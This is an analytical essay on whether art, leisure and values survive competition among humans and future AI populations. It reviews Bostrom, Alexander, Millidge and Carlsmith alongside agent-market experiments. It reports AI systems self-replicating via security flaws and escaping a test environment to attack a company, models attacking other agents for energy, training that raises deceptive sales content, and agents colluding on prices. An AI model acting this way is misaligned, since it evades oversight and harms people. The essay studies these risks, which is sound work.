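In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom asks whether activities such as humour, games, music, dancing and friendship would survive free competition among future minds. People enjoy them because the capacity to do so helped their ancestors, or at least did not hurt them much. That does not guarantee that it will help in the future, and the most successful minds might do nothing but dull, intense work.

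Bostrom thinks that many elaborate human displays, such as difficult poems and great feasts, persist because they are hard-to-fake signs of skill or wealth. Minds that could let a trusted inspector examine their accounts and programs would need fewer resources to prove the same things. His argument about the function of these displays rests more on biology than on economic history.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 17* replies that audits already exist. An accounting firm could certify a man's wealth, fitness and social skills, yet men don't court women with certificates. Others in the discussion suggest several reasons:

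- The first man to try it would look strange, which is itself a bad signal.
- Showing someone a bank statement suggests poor social skills.
- People like to send the same signal in several ways, such as a good suit and a good house.

These replies suggest that a poem shows more than an audit can, and that customs can persist even when an alternative uses fewer resources. But they hold only if people judge each other by custom and taste. A firm choosing between two AI contractors might care only about their test results.

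An artist in the same discussion objects more strongly. He regards art as the opposite of useful and is disturbed by any attempt to explain it as display. He may be right about why people love art, but Bostrom worries that minds that love art, however deeply, could lose out to minds that don't.

Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that if consciousness did not help minds compete, the result could be "a Disneyland with no children", an economy of highly advanced machines with nobody conscious to enjoy anything.

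### Rats who give up art

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) addresses slack more directly. He imagines rats arriving on an empty island, where they eat well and make art. After a few generations the island is full. Some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly more of their young survive. Eventually no rat makes art, and any who take it up again soon die out.

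Alexander then gives four reasons why human life is not already like this. Spare resources have sometimes let people ignore competition for a while. Physical limits also restrain exploitation, since even a cruel slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Competitors can sometimes gain by giving people what they want, as shops do, and people can agree to restrain themselves. He fears that technology will weaken most of these protections. He uses the spread of farming as one illustration, but he argues mainly from the logic of competition.

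The history is hard to reconcile with the story of the rats. Many human populations had filled their land, at least in the sense that more people meant lower wages, and they kept making art. Art may have had a hidden use, or selection against it may have been slow. Suppose that families who give up art start as one in a thousand and raise 1 percent more surviving children in each generation. They would need about 690 generations to become a majority. That is some 17,000 years, longer than farming has existed. With a 5 percent advantage, they would need about 3,500 years. If one in every hundred of their children took up art again, that would cancel the 1 percent advantage almost exactly.

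So art could survive for all of recorded history even if Alexander is right about where competition leads. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* also relies on a condition that no preindustrial population met, which is that minds can edit themselves and each other. Alexander expects love, family, art and hobbies to disappear when such minds compete fiercely. A medieval lord could forbid his tenants to dance, but he couldn't remove their wish to dance or stop their children from having it. Competition could remove such a wish from editable minds without any families dying out first.

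Alexander sees one faint hope, though he calls the second half of the essay "total crackpottery". In the Game of Life, simple mathematical rules turn squares on a grid on or off, and patterns can arise that move and even copy themselves. Transactions among trillions of tiny economic agents might form similar patterns, which could evolve into new creatures for whom the economy would be like the laws of physics. These creatures might then end up in a Malthusian trap of their own.

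### Did competition create human values?

Beren Millidge draws nearly the opposite lesson in a December 2025 talk in San Diego. He argues that human beings evolved under Malthusian competition, so it can't always destroy what they value. In his account, kindness, friendship and a sense of justice exist because groups whose members cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Play and curiosity help animals explore, and anger helps them punish cheats.

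Millidge's evidence comes mostly from biology. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so many kinds coexist. This counts against the fear that competition must make everyone identical. It is weaker evidence that things people value, such as friendship, would survive competition, since species can be diverse without having any of them, as Millidge more or less grants.

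Millidge thinks that cooperative values develop only under certain conditions:

1. Many agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
2. They can gain from dealing with each other, because their aims are not completely opposed.
3. Cheating and deception are possible, but the agents have ways to prevent or punish them.
4. They remember past dealings and have reputations.
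5. They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
6. They can't work out the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as a ban on stealing.

A farming example shows why repeated dealings matter. Suppose helping a neighbour with the harvest takes one day's work and saves the neighbour three. Two neighbours who help each other each gain two days a year. A neighbour who accepts help and gives none gains three days, but only once. If p is the chance that the two will still be neighbours the following year, continued helping is worth 2/(1 − p) days in total. That is more than 3 when p is above one-third, so a farmer does better by returning the help of a settled neighbour, but not that of a family passing through. A lord who can order his tenants to bring in his harvest may also gain nothing by returning their help, which is why the first condition matters.

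Millidge gives several reasons why AI systems might not meet these conditions. One system might become far stronger than the rest, or systems might merge instead of trading. A system that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers would have less to trade than two people with many interests. If systems could read each other's thoughts, cheating might become impossible, and the values that people developed to deal with cheats would lose their purpose. Very capable systems might calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and so not need rules. He still thinks AI systems could cooperate much better than people do, because they could communicate faster and remember longer.

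Some readers who discussed the talk online doubted that this kind of cooperation would include human beings. They thought AI systems could be loyal to each other and indifferent to people, much as people have cooperated with each other while treating other animals badly. One reader compared AI systems to corporations, which keep contracts and care about their reputations, and thought a world of nothing but corporations would be dead.

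Another reader distinguished between caring about a friend and helping one for some benefit. Someone who helps only for the benefit will stop when it ends. An AI system could also work out when to explore or punish without feeling anything like curiosity or anger. This is a serious problem for Millidge's argument, because the useful behaviour could exist without the feeling that people value. Humans evolved both, perhaps because feelings were the easiest way to produce the behaviour in an animal, but AI systems might produce it some other way.

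Millidge also argues that slack does little to produce things worth having. He thinks that without competition, creatures mostly drift at random, and that most random changes are bad. This is reasonable for genes, because mutations are random, but much less convincing for people, who can choose how to spend their free time. English labourers after the plague seem to have chosen more rest. The masons who carved details that nobody on the ground would see were also acting on purpose. When a reader objected that no natural force reliably produces good things, Millidge agreed, and said he claimed only that competition sometimes can.

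His claim is therefore about function, and he uses human history mainly as illustration. The preindustrial evidence on religion might support his claim better than the plankton example does. If demanding forms of worship kept free-riders out, then competition sometimes supported an activity that people also valued for itself.

### Could good values keep up with values that only grow?

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. He distinguishes between work, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. When a guard watches a family's children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. Human workers could become useless while human values kept their power, because machines would do the work on people's behalf.

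Values might still do badly in competition, for two different reasons. The sides may be in something like an arms race, where both would rather spend less on weapons and might agree to do so. Or one side's values may give it an advantage. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about problems of the first kind, because everybody gains from solving them. He thinks Alexander's essay does not distinguish the two kinds clearly enough.

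Carlsmith questions a common assumption among writers on AI, that good values need not be a disadvantage. They assume this because someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paperclips both need resources first, so each can copy the other's methods until it is time to use the resources. Carlsmith thinks this may fail, and his main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and would refuse a deal to avoid such waste that even a paperclip maximiser would accept. Good agents may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie, protecting fragile human bodies, or stopping to think about whether they are doing the right thing.

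A small difference in spending adds up over a long competition. Suppose two civilisations start out equal, and each can grow 2 percent a year by reinvesting everything. If one diverts a tenth of its investment to festivals, it grows 1.8 percent a year. After a thousand years, it has about 12 percent of their combined total.

The festive civilisation could avoid this by waiting, an idea Assadi traces to Carl Shulman. It could compete as hard as its rivals until it was safe, and only then start spending on what it valued. In the example, it would still have half of everything after a thousand years. But it would have to be able to defend its share, and its members would still have to want festivals after going without them for so long.

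One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated a roughly 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in space, because attackers would have to send forces over enormous distances. By that estimate, ignoring the locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. Another reader replied that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. These numbers are little more than guesses, because nobody has evidence about wars between galaxies.

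Levine and Modica's work on conquest suggests one limit on locusts. In their model, a country that turns all its output into more people has nothing left to fight with. The most dangerous rival would therefore limit its population and spend the surplus on weapons, so its restraint would not make its neighbours any safer.

Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts could have some value. The locusts would need science and great intelligence, and perhaps any mind that understands itself is conscious. He is less confident that they would have pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. He concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, though he worries that whoever enforced those limits could become a tyrant.

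His argument is about slack, but he makes almost no use of preindustrial history. He does warn against drawing conclusions from the recent success of liberal societies, because a century is a short time to learn which political systems compete best. That is a fair reply to Millidge, who notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### What could hold competition back?

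Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. They are a world government, strong agreements among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any of them could give people slack by protecting them from rivals who devote fewer resources to things people value.

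A world government could change what competition rewards, though no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did could still collapse. Bostrom's 2004 paper proposes something similar, a global policy that would reward future minds for keeping the activities people value. A government could do this by taxing minds that only work and subsidising those that also play.

Assadi cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of people reaching an agreement without a government. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They watched each other and needed no outside authority. On a larger scale, many countries agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

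AI systems might reach such agreements more easily if they could show each other their programs. Assadi doubts that this would be enough, partly because an AI system may find its own inner workings as hard to understand as humans find the brain. He also describes a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament. Contestants had to write an inspection program that looked honest to expert readers but let one side cheat. The winning program could identify an object as a nuclear weapon even if the object contained hardly any nuclear material, so a country could pretend to have dismantled weapons it had kept.

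His historical example of strong defence is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time, farmers couldn't reach the most isolated hunter-gatherers there, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering.

Assadi then gives a formula for the lowest reasonable estimate of the danger:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defence, if there is neither)

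If each of the three protections has a 50 percent chance of existing when the earlier ones don't, an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent likely. For that likelihood to fall below 1 percent, each protection would need a chance of about 80 percent. These figures assume that humanity doesn't die out first and that competition is certain to take over if all three protections are missing.

The preindustrial record gives some reason to doubt that last assumption. Much of Europe and Asia had no common government, no lasting agreement among rival powers and no reliable defence against invasion, but people there kept many of their festivals and arts. Conquerors often adopted the pleasures of the people they conquered, a process that Assadi's three conditions leave out. But he is concerned with a far longer future, in which even slow selection would have time to work.

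Assadi uses history as evidence but warns against relying too much on modern experience. Technology now changes so quickly that a practice suited to one period may be out of date before it spreads everywhere. If technology stopped changing, he argues, selection might have time to spread such practices everywhere. England's 350 years of stagnation before 1600 offer a rough test, and the country still had dozens of feast days near the end of that period. But 350 years is only about fourteen generations, which is very little time for selection.

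## Would the conditions that left slack hold among competing AI populations?

In late 2026, developers and their customers decide how many copies of an AI system to run, and the developers keep the income. A copy that does profitable work can't use the money to run a second copy or choose to work less. In this respect AI systems resemble horses more than peasants, since the number of horses depended on what their owners could earn from them.

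That could change if AI systems gained control of their own copying, or if so many firms ran copies that nobody could limit the total. Preindustrial societies had slack because population adjusted slowly, land earned rent, customs limited births, tastes were hard to change, and societies seldom replaced one another. Most of these conditions would probably hold less well among competing AI systems. Rent is the main exception, but it would go to whoever owned the hardware and energy.

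### Who decides how many copies run?

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes two ways AI systems could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standards and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Free Malthusian competition falls under the other, an "ecosystem" scenario in which selection comes from an open environment that nobody manages.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that today's AI systems are fully domesticated. Deception helps a moth survive, he says, but a language model's future doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That claim seems too strong, because if misleading sales pitches sell more, a firm may keep the version of the model that writes them, even though the model has no stake in the outcome.

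Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can also go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. One of Boudry's readers adds that in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These cases show that agents can escape control for a while. A lasting population would also need hardware and electricity, which its members would have to pay for or keep stealing.

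The two sides disagree less about what would happen if control failed. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his co-authors want human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced their paper.

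But human control would not guarantee slack. A dairy farmer competing against cheaper milk has little reason to keep cows that produce less, no matter how contented they are. If developers compete hard, they may similarly stop their systems from doing anything customers won't pay for.

Developers could limit copying much as late marriage limited births. For instance, a developer could refuse to run a copy unless it earned twice its running cost. But a rival could serve the customers that developer turned away, so a lasting limit would need a law or an agreement among most developers. A developer that ignored the limit could gain ground within weeks, whereas families who ignored the custom of late marriage could do so only over generations.

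AI agents have not been good at agreeing on limits themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in GovSim, a test in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it. It also cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even though they would have given up nothing by coordinating. The fishers of Alanya did better, but they had known each other for years and could watch each other's boats.

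### How quickly would a surplus disappear?

A farming family with more than it needed might raise an extra child or two, who took over a decade to grow up, while a firm with a spare computer can start another copy of an AI system in minutes.

The half-life formula used for England, ln 2 / (a · g), shows how much this might matter. In England, g, which measures how strongly population growth responds to income, was about 0.065 a decade. Suppose it is 0.5 a month for AI systems, so that their number grows by about 41 percent a month when they earn twice what they cost to run. With a = 0.5, the half-life is 0.69/0.25, or just under three months.

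The table applies the same equations to other sources of slack, using a = 0.5 in both columns.

| | England before 1800 | Invented AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of a surplus | About 210 years | Under 3 months |
| Productivity growth that keeps income at twice subsistence | 2.3 percent a decade | 19 percent a month |
| Extra deaths or shutdowns that raise subsistence income by 22 percent | 1.3 percent of the population a decade | 10 percent of copies a month |

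Productivity growth of 19 percent a month is an eightfold increase every year, so a golden age would need extremely fast progress. Shutting down some copies would do little for the rest, because owners would quickly replace them. Nobody has measured g for AI systems, and the value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

The population could not grow this fast for long, because every copy needs hardware, and chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. If the supply of hardware doubled every two years, it would grow by about 3 percent a month. More efficient software could fit more copies onto the same machines, but chips and power would probably still limit growth. The population might then adjust slowly without leaving the copies any surplus.

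### Who would collect the rent?

The subsistence income of an AI copy is its running cost, including the price of the hardware it uses. Suppose a copy earns 3 units a month and spends 1 on electricity. At first, someone who rents a computer cheaply can run the copy and keep nearly 2 units. But anyone else with the software can start an identical copy if they have a computer, so people bid up the rent until it reaches 2 units. Running a copy then earns no profit, and the surplus has gone to the computers' owners before the population has grown.

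If providing a new computer costs only half a unit a month, owners will build more. Rents will then fall towards half a unit, unless chips, electricity or building sites run short. In that case, the owners of whatever is scarce will collect the rent, as medieval landowners did. A developer can also collect rent on a model that nobody else has, until a rival matches it or someone steals it.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions and used energy for every token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) they produced. The simulation switched off any model that ran out of energy. In the competitive version, which instructed each model to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds in all five runs. The other two ran out of energy in every run,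 the largest after about five rounds on average.

The two larger models paid more per token, but they also wrote more, and they earned about half of what they spent or less. When every model paid the same price per token, none ran out. But that version also cut the price by at least 50 percent for every model, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from charging larger models more. Still, a model at subsistence that thinks at length has to earn enough from its thinking to pay for it.

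Peasants could rest in January because an extra day's work produced almost nothing. An AI system might have similar free time if it had no customers at night. But a data centre can serve customers in other time zones or use spare hours for training, so its owner would usually lose more by leaving it idle than a peasant did by resting.

#### Could human wages fall below subsistence?

Competition from AI could also reduce human wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers AI that can replace people in every job, including physical work. He assumes that workers earn what one more worker would add to output and that some essential input, such as land or energy, can't keep increasing.

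Suppose labour has a weight of 0.5 in production, machinery and buildings 0.3, and land 0.2. If AI increases the supply of labour a hundredfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 90 percent. If machinery and buildings also increase a hundredfold, wages fall by 60 percent. Productivity would then have to rise to two and a half times its original level to restore them.

Barnett thinks this could happen for many years, because AI would also speed up invention. But he expects physical limits to eventually slow innovation while the number of AI systems keeps growing. In a human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks. If AI systems can do the same work, they can replace the missing workers, and wages can fall to what it costs to run an AI system.

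AI could also make food more expensive by competing for land. An acre of solar panels produces more than ten times as much energy as an acre of wheat. If electricity for computers became valuable enough, the computers' owners could outbid farmers for land.

Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. He argues that this could happen even if, as a common reply holds, people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a job in which they give up less by working than an AI system would. People could then find work, but it might not pay enough to buy food. He takes more seriously the possibility that laws will protect human jobs or that customers will prefer human workers, and his odds allow for both.

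The argument depends heavily on AI being able to do everything. If some essential tasks still needed people, wages for those tasks could rise as everything else became cheaper. Low wages would not make everyone poor, because people who owned land, hardware or shares in AI companies could live on rent, and governments could tax some of that rent and share it out. But competing owners might have to spend much of their rent on new hardware to keep up with each other, as rival lords spent theirs on soldiers.

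### Would an AI's tastes survive competition?

Selection changed human tastes very slowly, if at all. AI developers can change a system's behaviour much faster, by rewriting its instructions or retraining it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a market selects among agents with different instructions. Each market had 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

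One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged 1 unit per token but had no fines. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one that had a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. For comparison, they ran a version without prices that removed two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they couldn't plan around them.

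| | Correct answers, first and last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 → 94 | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37 → 10 | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38 → 67 | 310 → 383 |

In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though nobody was selecting against it. Agents that worked carefully used more tokens but earned no more, so they went bankrupt sooner. By the end, some agents had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

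This is the closest experimental counterpart to Alexander's rats who give up art. It happened quickly: the market replaced about two agents a round, or 50 in total, so the whole population turned over only two and a half times. In the earlier example, families who gave up art had a 1 percent advantage and needed about 690 generations to become a majority. The market changed faster because the advantage was far larger and one rewording could completely change an agent's habits.

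The result depends on paying agents as much for wrong answers as for right ones, which no sensible customer would accept. When mistakes were penalized, the same kind of selection made agents more careful. Competition threatens work that customers can't or don't check, and it would threaten an agent's pastimes in the same way if nobody paid for them. The experiment also stopped before the population reached equilibrium. In the last round, the average agent in the second market spent 160 units on tokens and earned 100, so it was still drawing on its starting balance.

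Pilgrim and colleagues changed only the agents' instructions, so the underlying model would presumably work carefully again with different ones. The instructions are like the lord's ban on dancing, which didn't stop people from wanting to dance.

Retraining can change the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

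With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5 percent of the time. The share containing false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. But when Llama trained on social media posts, the share containing false information fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though its posts became slightly more popular.

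El and Zou tracked five kinds of harmful content in both models, and it became more common in nine of the ten cases. The abstract is misleading about the trade-off because it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from one training method with a 14 percent rise in deception from the other. The gain in persuasion seems real, since human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. On this evidence, competitive training usually makes a model somewhat less honest, but most of its messages still contain no false claims.

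#### Could copying protect values instead?

Children never share all their parents' values, but a computer can copy a model without error. If developers gave a system good values, a billion copies could all have them. Selection can only act on differences, so if the copies were identical, it could not make worse values more common.

Some writers on AI therefore expect values and competition to "decouple", so that a system could safely put off pursuing what it values until it had won. We can't learn from the preindustrial record whether this would work, because no human society could determine what its descendants would want.

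A competitive system, however, has to keep improving, and an improved version, unlike an exact copy, may have slightly different goals from the original. Checking for this takes time. Suppose two lines of systems start with equal resources, and each redesign increases a line's resources by half. The careful line takes twelve months over each redesign, and the careless one takes ten. After ten years, the careful line has grown 58-fold and the careless one 130-fold, which gives the careless one 69 percent of their combined resources.

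But the careless line may no longer have the values it started with. If each of its twelve redesigns had a 10 percent chance of changing its values, the chance that all twelve left them intact is only 28 percent. Competition in this example rewards systems that place little weight on whether their successors share their values. It would not reward complete carelessness, because successors that had nothing in common with the original might abandon whatever had made it successful. Values might therefore keep drifting under competition, but more slowly than resources change hands.

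This argument is weaker if an AI system's values are easy to check, or if one power becomes strong enough to end the competition. AI systems might eventually find it easy to confirm that a successor shares their values. For now, developers can't reliably read a model's values from its internal workings, so they judge mainly by what it says and does.

### How quickly could one group replace another?

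In the earlier example, kingdoms without temples won 55 percent of their wars and needed 22 rounds, or 4,400 years, to become a majority. If AI firms competed for customers once a month, 22 rounds would take less than two years.

Markets may also favour the frugal side more reliably than wars did. Customers can compare two services on price and test results, while a smaller kingdom could win a war through luck, terrain or a good general. If the frugal firm won three times out of four, most firms would be frugal within five rounds.

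Imitation could slow this down or speed it up. Temples could survive if one temple-free kingdom in ten started building them between wars. Making both competition and imitation a thousand times faster would not change that balance. But if frugal firms won three times out of four, and one in ten of them took up the luxury between rounds, more than three-quarters of firms would remain frugal. Frugality would die out only if at least one in three did so.

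It isn't obvious why so many expensive habits would spread among competing AI systems. Conquerors took up silk and music because they enjoyed them, while a firm has little reason to copy a rival's expensive habit unless customers or staff like it. Some customers may prefer an AI system that jokes or writes poems, and those traits could spread. Useful techniques would probably spread much faster. A peasant's children had to learn to plough from the beginning, but according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolving AI systems could inherit what earlier ones had learned and improve themselves by design.

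Mountains and seas protected some human societies from their rivals. Governments could protect AI systems by keeping out foreign competitors or giving them work without open bidding, though software crosses borders more easily than armies do. Sellers could also agree not to undercut each other. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Yingtao Tian in which AI agents learned to coordinate their prices. Such an agreement would preserve a surplus at the customers' expense, but new sellers would have a reason to undercut the agreed price.

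So far, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. This limits the variety that selection can act on and makes agreements easier to reach. Both advantages would shrink if such models became cheap to train.

### How do AI agents behave when resources run short?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in a simulated world where agents use energy and die when it runs out. In one test, two agents stood next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no more to gather. They could share energy, or kill each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

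Judging by the reported percentages, each model probably had only six trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. A real drive to survive should not depend so much on the prompt's wording. The agents may have been continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested, but that behavior would still matter if people put such agents in charge of real resources.

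In *The Energy Society*, no agent in the competitive version gave energy away. When Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise the group's total energy instead, one model spent 29 percent of its turns on donations. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which used the energy inefficiently. Those two stayed active longer, but two smaller models sometimes ran out of energy, and on average every model earned less than it spent.

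Conversation also used a lot of energy. The agents could advise each other before choosing their jobs, which helped them avoid picking the same one. Without this stage, agents in the competitive version clashed 21 times per run instead of about 13, but four of the five models earned more per unit of energy. Strong competition might therefore remove conversation, even though it helped the agents coordinate, if talking used more energy than the coordination was worth.

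Competition does not always make agents less cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, who had agents play a giving game for ten generations and let the more successful half of each generation survive. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The increase gives some support to Millidge's view that competition can favour cooperation, but the experiment could not rule out that the changes came from how each model tends to rewrite its strategies rather than from selection.

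These experiments lasted between a few rounds and about a thousand steps, and most used older or smaller models than the best now available. The agents did not own hardware, pay market rents or build up savings that could protect them for years. The researchers chose which behaviour to reward, and usually chose the agents' goals as well. The results show that prices and instructions can change behaviour quickly, but not what competition would lead to in the long run, or whether an agent values anything for its own sake.

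They also provide little evidence of what agents would do with slack. When tokens were cheap in *The Energy Society*, every agent in the competitive version earned at least one and a half times what it spent, but each still worked on at least 97 percent of its turns. The agents were told to maximise their energy, and their only alternatives to working were giving energy away or doing nothing.

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents more freedom. In an earlier trial with no population limit, the number of agents grew exponentially, and the cost of running them led the researchers to use only one cheap model. They later capped the population at 60. When energy was plentiful and the population had reached the cap, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed put, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring.
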